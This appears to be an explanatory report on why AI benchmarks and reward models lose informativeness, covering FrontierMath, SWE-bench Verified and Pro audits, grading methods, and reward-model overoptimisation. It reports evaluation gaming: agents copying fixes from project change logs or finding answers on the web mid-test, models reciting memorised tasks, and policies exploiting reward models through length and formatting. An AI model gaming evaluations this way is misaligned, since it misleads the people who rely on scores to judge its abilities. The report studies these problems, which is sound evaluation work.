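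*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a leading score of 94% by September 2026. The rise from 50% in six months reflects both better models and a corrected answer key. The models still improved a great deal. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, solving all but one of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

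OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which could cast doubt on all these scores. It has exclusive access to all 290 private problems in the old main set and to the solutions of 237. Epoch AI held back the other 53 solutions as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no sign that access inflated the scores, but with so few solutions held back, the check could miss a moderate advantage.

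FrontierMath's design also made it a good target for AI developers. Its problems are text only, a program can grade them, and experts can solve them in hours or days. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes nearly the same design and declares it obsolete. Questions that a program can grade are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so developers can train models directly on similar problems.

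Epoch AI has since dropped the requirement that humans can solve the problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 questions posed by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models must submit a proof that a computer can check, and they get $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none, so the initial scores are almost the same as they were on FrontierMath.

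### The claim that lifetimes are shrinking

For years, people have been saying that benchmarks wear out too fast. Douwe Kiela and colleagues made the point in 2021 with the chart that accompanied Dynabench, a platform for tests that people keep updating. Ott and colleagues extended it to thousands of benchmarks in 2022. In April 2023, Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reported that progress had mostly stopped on about 50 tests. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

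Even the best-known chart on the subject, which Kiela and colleagues updated in 2023 for the company Contextual AI, doesn't show benchmark lifespans steadily shortening. Models matched people on GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year, and did so even faster on SuperGLUE, its intended longer-lasting replacement. The curves for the harder benchmarks that followed were slightly less steep.

Even so, the claim that benchmarks are saturating faster is now common. The LessWrong essay describes saturation "at an ever increasing rate". HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that the chance of a benchmark lasting more than a year is shrinking fast. Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks* goes further, saying that AI masters new benchmarks within about 12 months. Its main example is a rise on SWE-bench from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year, but the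 first score is from the original benchmark and the second is from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset that did not exist until the year after the first score.

Comparing only benchmarks that have already saturated would make lifetimes seem to shrink even if nothing had changed. In late 2026, a list of saturated benchmarks from 2025 would include only those that lasted less than two years, because any that will last longer would not have saturated yet. Benchmarks from 2020 would have had six years to saturate, so their list would include slower ones.

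The remedy is to include the unsaturated benchmarks, counting each one's current age as a minimum for its lifespan. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan-Meier estimate. In an invented example of six benchmarks, three saturated after 8, 14 and 24 months, and the other three are still unsaturated at 10, 18 and 30 months. The median lifespan of the three that saturated is 14 months.

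The Kaplan-Meier estimate instead calculates, for each month in which a benchmark saturated, the share of benchmarks still under observation that did not saturate, and multiplies these shares together.

| Month | Under observation | Share that got through | Estimated share still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 14 | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 24 | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |

Only four benchmarks are still under observation at month 14, because one has already saturated and another is only 10 months old. The newer benchmark is included for its first 10 months, then leaves the sample without being counted as saturated. The estimated share of benchmarks not yet saturated first falls below half at month 24, so the estimated median life is 24 months, ten months longer than an estimate based only on the saturated benchmarks.

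### What the real dates support

Scores have reached 90% on ten of the thirteen benchmarks in the first table, after a median of 23 months. Including the other three raises the median only to 24 months, because there are so few of them.

However, this estimate is very sensitive to the software used for a single test. ARC-AGI-3 counts as finished after six months because of its score with OpenAI's adapter. If the score from the standard interface is used instead, ARC-AGI-3 becomes the fourth unfinished benchmark. The estimated share of benchmarks still below 90% after month 24 then rises from 47% to 51%, which moves the median from 24 months to 34.

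A single median also obscures how much longer older benchmarks lasted than newer ones. The four from 2019 to 2021 took between 34 and 73 months to reach 90%. For the nine released since November 2023, the Kaplan-Meier median is 22 months, regardless of how ARC-AGI-3 is counted.

Another way to compare older and newer benchmarks, without a survival estimate, is to check which ones reached 90% in their first 24 months. None of the four older benchmarks did, but four of the five from November 2023 to November 2024 did, all except OSWorld. If age made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Starting difficulty doesn't explain why the older tests lasted longer, since top scores began near 45% on MMLU and HumanEval but at 2% on FrontierMath, one of the newer tests.

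The older group has a selection problem of its own, which weakens this evidence for shrinking lifetimes. People still talk about MMLU and ARC-AGI partly because they lasted. GLUE and SuperGLUE came out in 2018 and 2019, went out of date quickly and have dropped off most lists. If we add them to the older group and count them as finished when models reached human level, the standard Kiela and colleagues used, then two of the six older benchmarks finished within 24 months. A difference between the groups at least as large as the one that remains would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The dates fit the claim that prominent benchmarks go out of date faster than they did five years ago, but eleven benchmarks, chosen for being well known, can't establish it.

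Censoring, which happens when observation of a benchmark stops before it reaches 90%, can also bias the results. The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to how soon the benchmark would have reached that score, but developers drop tests that have become uninteresting. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra has no scores for MMLU, MATH, HumanEval or either of the newer SWE-bench versions, and it replaces OSWorld with a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, on which the model got 72.6%. If developers tend to abandon a benchmark shortly before it would reach 90%, the estimate overstates how long benchmarks last. The original SWE-bench differs because attention moved to its Verified subset ten months after the original's release, when scores on the original still had plenty of room to improve.

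The data don't support a suggestion by a host of Epoch AI's podcast that most benchmarks now last only months. In the table, only ARC-AGI-3 reached 90% within a year, and only with the adapter. In the broader sample that Akhtar and colleagues studied, many of even the oldest benchmarks were not highly saturated, though some may have remained so because few people still run new models on them.

If benchmarks' lives really have become shorter, faster progress is only one possible reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits S-shaped curves to about 40 benchmarks. Recent benchmarks may have steeper curves, which would shorten their lives even if models improved at a constant rate.

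The time a benchmark takes to go from 50% to 90% may matter more than its whole life to someone who has to replace it, because a score of 50% is an obvious point to start work on a successor. This rise took at least 24 months on MMLU, 23 on MATH, 20 on GPQA Diamond and 16 on SWE-bench Verified. It took at most nine months on ARC-AGI-2 and at most six on FrontierMath, though part of the FrontierMath rise came from the corrected answer key. The benchmarks still below 90% don't prove that the wait is longer for them, since at their latest scores SWE-bench Pro had been past 50% for only six months, Humanity's Last Exam for at least seven and OSWorld for nine.

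## Why can a score stop being informative before the test is solved?

In April 2026 a model scored above 90% on SWE-bench Verified for the first time. By then OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, had abandoned it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February when the record was 80.9%, argued that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then retracted that advice in July after auditing Pro as well.

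### How hidden tests grade a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the original benchmark, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task began as a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that a human programmer had since resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or set of changes to the code. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

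A program grades the patch without human review. It applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has never seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This is cheap and consistent, but the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every possible one. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes and can also draw diagrams of it. The issue was a request for the diagrams to show the type of each value, such as text or a number. The original programmer's solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. A model that draws perfect diagrams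 using a function with a different name fails with an import error before any test checks the diagrams.

### The 2024 repair

OpenAI first tried to fix such problems by removing the bad tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

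GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but the faulty tasks had also made GPT-4o look weaker than it was. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The screening did not address leaks of test tasks into training data. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, because they all came from public projects.

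### A ceiling of about 84%

In the six months before OpenAI's withdrawal, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The remaining tasks were either too hard for the models or flawed. To find out which, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one.

The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, like the function name in pylint. In another 26, the tests checked for extra behaviour that the description didn't mention. One of these came from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a programmer had fixed three issues at once. The benchmark's description covers only one of the issues, but the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had various problems.

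These numbers imply a ceiling for the whole benchmark:

- share of tasks reviewed: 138/500 = 0.276
- share of all tasks found flawed: 0.276 × 0.594 = 0.164
- ceiling: 1 - 0.164 = 0.836, or about 84%

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) finds the same 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the resulting ceiling of 83.6% is right, a record of 80.9% was already about 97% of what a perfect programmer could have scored, which would explain why progress had slowed.

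The calculation makes the overly strict assumption that nobody can honestly solve a flawed task. OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" but concedes that some models might think of adding a function like `get_annotation`, so the true ceiling is probably somewhat above 84%. The calculation also assumes that the other 362 tasks are sound. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests are unlikely to reject correct work, but they could still accept incorrect work. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being troublesome, so the 59.4% of them that are flawed can't be used to estimate the share in the rest of the benchmark or to conclude that most of Verified is broken.

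The audit also changed some outside opinions. Epoch AI had once described the error rate in Verified as relatively low, but its current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed".

### How models got past the ceiling

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, according to an online reference page also titled *SWE-bench*. That is about 470 of the 500 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks that have no known flaw, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed some of these correctly, but there is strong evidence that models also remember answers.

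OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests use a new setting called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly mentioned in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning correctly included the fact that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. Its training had covered later versions of Django, which helped it meet a requirement missing from the description.

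OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to try different ways of getting a model to reproduce details of a task. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact change to the code. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 wrote an exact fix after seeing a short piece of the description. GPT-5 could have given the answers away by accident, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this, and its staff read the examples it published.

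This proves that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points they gained from having seen them, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found other leaks. Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found that 32.67% of successful patches were for tasks whose issue text or comments contained the solution. Liang and colleagues (2025) found that models could name the paths of the relevant files up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. Models can presumably guess many file paths because programmers organise projects in similar ways, so a correct path alone is weak evidence of memory.

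Answers can also leak during the test, even if the questions were kept out of the training data. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) finding answers on the live web during an evaluation.

### SWE-Bench Pro lasted five months as the replacement

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) seemed to solve both problems. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects. Deng and colleagues published 731 of the tasks and kept the rest private, including 276 from the code of start-ups. The published tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share their own code too. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on that code, though a licence can't physically stop them. They also left out trivial fixes, so the average solution changes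 107 lines across four files.

To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests use. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. Some of it may also arise because detailed instructions make tasks easier.

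Before recommending Pro in February 2026, OpenAI checked it for leaks. It found some, but they were rarer and less serious than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Others also moved to Pro, including the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would now track the benchmark.

Scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The 23.3% figure makes the rise look steeper than it was, because it comes from GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting with a $2 limit on each attempt. At a high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% in the main results of Deng and colleagues, which did not use the limit. So about 16 of the 57 points could have come from a bigger budget rather than better models.

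In the July audit of Pro, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task. The table compares the results with those for Verified.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public set |
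|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | o3 often failed | automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Flawed share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |
| Leading score OpenAI cited | 80.9% | 80.3% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of a popular AI coding test was broken. Some hidden tests were too strict, and some task descriptions left out requirements or were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

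On these figures, only 66% to 73% of Pro's tasks are sound, yet the leading model passed 80.3%. One reason is that tests that check too little raise scores by passing incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The remaining flawed tasks, whose flaws make honest success harder, make up 23% to 25% of the benchmark, depending on the review. That implies a ceiling of 75% to 77%, still a few points below the leading score.

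Leaks may explain some of the remainder. Programmers keep a log of every change to a project, and some models found the correct solution in this log and copied it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents in June for this reason. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, describes a version of Pro's official test environment modified to stop agents from getting answers from the log.

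Dropping Pro from the index changed which system ranked higher. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it above Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

OpenAI did not name a new replacement when it retracted its advice. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI also did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Without them, other people can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants developers to publish a record of audits and leak checks with every score, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. Developers already disclose some of this in footnotes. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on Pro in its launch page for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic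 said in its launch page for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged a subset of problems on both Verified and Pro.

### Patches that pass but are not good enough

Even when a task has no leak and a fair description, passing its tests is a lower standard than the one programmers apply in practice. METR measured the difference by recruiting four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who wrote each one.

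The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

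Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because the models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. Better prompting might also help. But a buyer would be badly mistaken to assume that a model with a score of 60% could finish 60% of real jobs unaided.

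One result in METR's study is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. If unfair tests caused most failures, they should have found more. But OpenAI studied tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's sample probably included many ordinary mistakes by weaker models. A model can also write a bad patch for a task with unfair tests. And with only 27 issues, the true share with a valid patch could be as high as 19%.

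There is better evidence that the tests let bad patches through. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) uses results from SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for Verified and applied them to the top 30 agents on Verified's public leaderboard. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's patches that had passed the original tests. At that rate, an agent with a score of 78% would lose about 14 points.

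### What pass/fail grading discards

SWE-bench scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues rescored published results from eight agent benchmarks and found that pass/fail scoring loses information in two ways.

One reason is that a few hundred passes and fails are too few to rank similar agents. On 1 September 2026, the ten best agents on Verified's public leaderboard scored between 76% and 80%, well below the scores that developers report for their newest models. The ten were within 3.6 points of each other, but the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more, so they were statistically tied.

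The stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 that had different scores. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly luck. The stricter tests did help to identify the leaders, by cutting the group statistically tied for first place from 23 agents to five.

A score also becomes less informative when many models can beat the passing standard. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests in which answers can be better or worse but never perfect. Its official score separates the ten best models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues passed any model that did at least as well as the median human contestant, all ten were tied, and five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests. They also calculated a version of Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index that compares models task by task. For the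 same set of answers, the index was 0.07 with the official score and 1.00 with pass/fail.

A benchmark's makers could respond by setting a stricter standard for success. Dong and colleagues tried this by requiring a model to match the contest winner, and compared results for models released before and after the end of 2025.

| Scoring rule on ALE-Bench | Groups among the ten best older models | Groups among the ten best newer models | Older models with a score of zero |
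|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if as good as the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass if as good as the winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The higher bar separates some of the newest models but makes nearly all the older ones look equally bad. A new version of a benchmark would normally add new tasks too, and this experiment did not test the effect of adding them.

The graded score in the last row measures how far a result gets from a weak baseline towards a strong reference, such as an expert's solution, and gives extra credit for going beyond it:

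score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

The score is the logarithm of the model's speedup divided by the logarithm of the expert's. Scores below 0 count as 0, and those above 3 as 3. If an expert makes a program run four times as fast as the baseline, a model that doubles the speed gets log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, one that matches the expert gets 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast gets 2. A pass/fail test set at the expert's level would treat the last two as equal. Each doubling of speed earns the same credit, and the limit of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average.

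Graded scores do not always help. On MLE-bench, which tests machine learning work, pass/fail grading separated the top ten into four groups and the graded score into only three. Pass/fail grading was already enough to distinguish the leaders, and extreme values in the underlying measurements made the graded averages noisier. Graded scoring also requires tasks with results that vary by degree. Dong and colleagues found no suitable quantity to measure in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not, so graded scores could not have kept that benchmark informative without a different kind of task.

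Keeping the measurements behind each pass or fail would help on about a fifth of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through typed commands. In one task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the query and checks whether it is fast enough, but doesn't keep the time. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Three of the models had the same number of passes. On a portfolio optimisation task, all three passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times as fast and the others only 1.3 times. With three attempts per task, the results were too noisy to rank the three models reliably overall.

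Pass/fail scores also leave out cost. Four agents with known prices tied on the full Terminal-Bench, but their median cost per attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. A company choosing between them might care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

### Test content ages

All the tasks in SWE-bench come from fixes programmers made before the end of 2023. Even with perfect tests and no leaks, a score on old tasks may be a poor guide to how a model will do on new ones. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this effect with LiveCodeBench, which records when each programming problem came out.

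Thomas and colleagues took the published results of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 and calculated each model's score for every month of problems. They then used a model's score on one month's problems to predict its score on a later month's. Predictions from one month before were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points, and predictions from 12 months before were off by 18.7. For these averages, they merged closely related models into 20 families so that near-duplicates would not count several times.

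This design holds the model fixed and changes only the problems, so the growing error can't be caused by models improving or reaching a ceiling. Uneven numbers of problems per month don't explain it either. When Thomas and colleagues used 32 problems from each month, the 12-month error was still about 8 points larger than the one-month error.

Leaks might explain part of the doubling over 12 months, since a model is more likely to have seen the older problems in training. Thomas and colleagues tested the effect of leaks on a related result, that predicting from the latest month alone had a 45% smaller error than predicting from the average of all earlier months. The error was still 39% smaller when they used only problems published after each model's training data ended. Recent problems are therefore more informative even without leaks, but it remains unclear how much of the doubling comes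 from leaks and how much from changes in the problems themselves.

LiveCodeBench also seems to age unusually fast. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 openly available models on 12 other datasets, covering subjects such as patents, court cases and medical papers. On those datasets, predicting a year's score from the previous year's gave an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 points when predicting from the average of all earlier years. Old scores can also be too low. GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific papers in a citation-matching test, but better on newer articles in a test of news questions.

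Much of this error affects all models alike, so it distorts their scores more than their order. On the monthly data from these datasets, using the latest score instead of the long-run average reduced the error by 20%. After Thomas and colleagues removed the error that all the models shared, the reduction was only 3%. But old data can favour the wrong model for years. In a test of sorting scientific papers by subject, the long-run average favoured Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years studied, even though a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them.

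## How often must a reward model be retrained as the model it trains improves?

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on, even if the prompts never change. Nobody has found a fixed interval at which it needs retraining. How long it lasts depends mainly on how far training has moved the policy, and experiments give a fairly good idea of how much reliability it loses as that distance grows.

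### Why the scores go wrong

Suppose a reward model is trained on pairs of answers between 50 and 200 words long, and people usually preferred the longer one because it left less out. A reward model that gives credit for length will do well on those pairs. Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers. At 800 words the extra length is padding, but the reward model's training data has no answers that long to teach it to penalise the padding. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

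More comparisons of the starting policy's answers would not fully solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that no reward model can represent human preferences perfectly, so any fit will have errors somewhere. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers will be as accurate as possible on those, but a different fit would be better for the answers the policy writes later. This remains true even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

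Simple random errors in the reward model would waste some of the training but would not make it harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes a case where the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any rise in the score is a rise in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. In the paper's experiments, true quality did fall, so the reward models must have had more damaging errors.

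### The 2022 law

To see when training starts to make answers worse, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

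They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point. For each answer sampled from the current policy, the calculation subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the starting policy from the logarithm of its probability under the current one, then averages the differences. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 20 nats, the policy's answers are typically e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as they were at the start. The ratio is so large because an answer may have hundreds of words, and small changes in the probability of each one multiply.

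For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed this formula, where d is the square root of the divergence:

R(d) = d(a - b ln d)

The constant a determines how fast the policy improves at first, and b determines how fast the improvement wears off. The slope of the curve is a - b - b ln d, which reaches zero at d = e^(a/b - 1). This is the peak, and training past it makes the policy worse. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a divergence of about 20 nats.

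| Divergence (nats) | d | True reward | Training steps, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 | 2.7 |

The last column relies on their finding that, without a penalty for moving away, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. That makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps.

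The peak is quite flat, so stopping at half or double the best divergence loses only 5% to 8% of the gain. But training for twice as many steps as the best number loses 39% of it, and training for 2.7 times as many loses all of it. These proportions follow from the formula for any values of a and b. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of when to stop.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the divergence at the peak, from 20 nats to 41. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes and b was lower for larger ones, so a modest improvement in a reward model can make it last much longer. Larger policies did not reach the peak any sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, although it gained less from the training.

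In these runs, the usual penalty on divergence worked like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's divergence but didn't increase the true reward at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits some newer methods, which train the policy directly on preferences with no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve. So developers can't avoid the decline by leaving out the reward model.

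But the law can't predict a retraining date, because a and b have to be measured for each combination of model, data and method. The divergence at the peak for one method can't be used for another either, because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to achieve a similar improvement than best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

### How much time more data buys

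Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons were harder to exploit, but found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed:

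σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit follows because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws beats the average by an amount that grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K exceeds that logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information.

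In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For the smallest reward model, the best true reward closely followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992. The fit was nearly as good for ln M, at 0.990, but much worse for a straight line in M, at 0.571. Both of the curves that fit well rise very slowly as data is added, since a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles ln M, from 6.4 to 12.6. A developer therefore can't make a frozen reward model last much longer by collecting a bigger dataset at the start.

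This evidence covers only small movements, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training policies. The pool size caps the divergence at about 9 nats. The proof also assumes that whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about which answers were good. Refreshing breaks that assumption, because training has already selected the current policy's answers for high scores. The proven limit therefore doesn't rule out that a thousand comparisons of current answers are worth far more than another thousand of old ones.

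### What fresh labels achieve

Wolf and colleagues tested this with four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model compared the policy's latest answers to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. With the first reward model, the true reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended below zero, but with the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence.

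This held even when the researchers discarded the comparisons from earlier rounds. The fourth reward model was then trained on as many comparisons as the first, so the improvement came from using newer comparisons rather than more of them. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked even better, but it quadrupled the amount of data. When the models were small, combining the old reward models by averaging either their scores or their internal weights did not work as well as pooling the data.

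The gains from retraining the reward model faded after three rounds, and in every round its scores diverged from the gold model's again once the policy had changed enough.

Retraining the reward model also does little for a policy that has already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average true reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero, despite the new reward models. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it discards earlier progress. The policy had only 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a frontier model. But a lab that retrains its reward model late will probably need an earlier copy of the policy to return to.

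### Refreshing without new labels

Fresh human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have tried to update the reward model without them.

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons. A comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely to write the two answers than the starting policy was. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of six. In theory, this lets the old data substitute for comparisons of current answers. Recalculating after every update would take too much computing, so they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 sampled answers.

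When a one-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarise forum posts with a frozen reward model, a gold model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model raised this to 73.6% for the same amount of policy training. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, the share rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only three or four percentage points.

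However, retraining the reward model may not explain most of the improvement. The method also changes the penalty on divergence. Each time the reward model is due for retraining, the penalty is reset to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy keep moving. In a separate single run, the frozen reward model gave a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. So about two thirds of the improvement came without retraining the reward model. The remaining four points could be partly due to chance, since repeated runs of the main experiment typically differed by two or three points.

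The weights were also much more even than the theory suggests. The raw weights for whole answers can be extremely large or small, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. As a result, most of the old comparisons probably counted almost equally in the retrained reward model.

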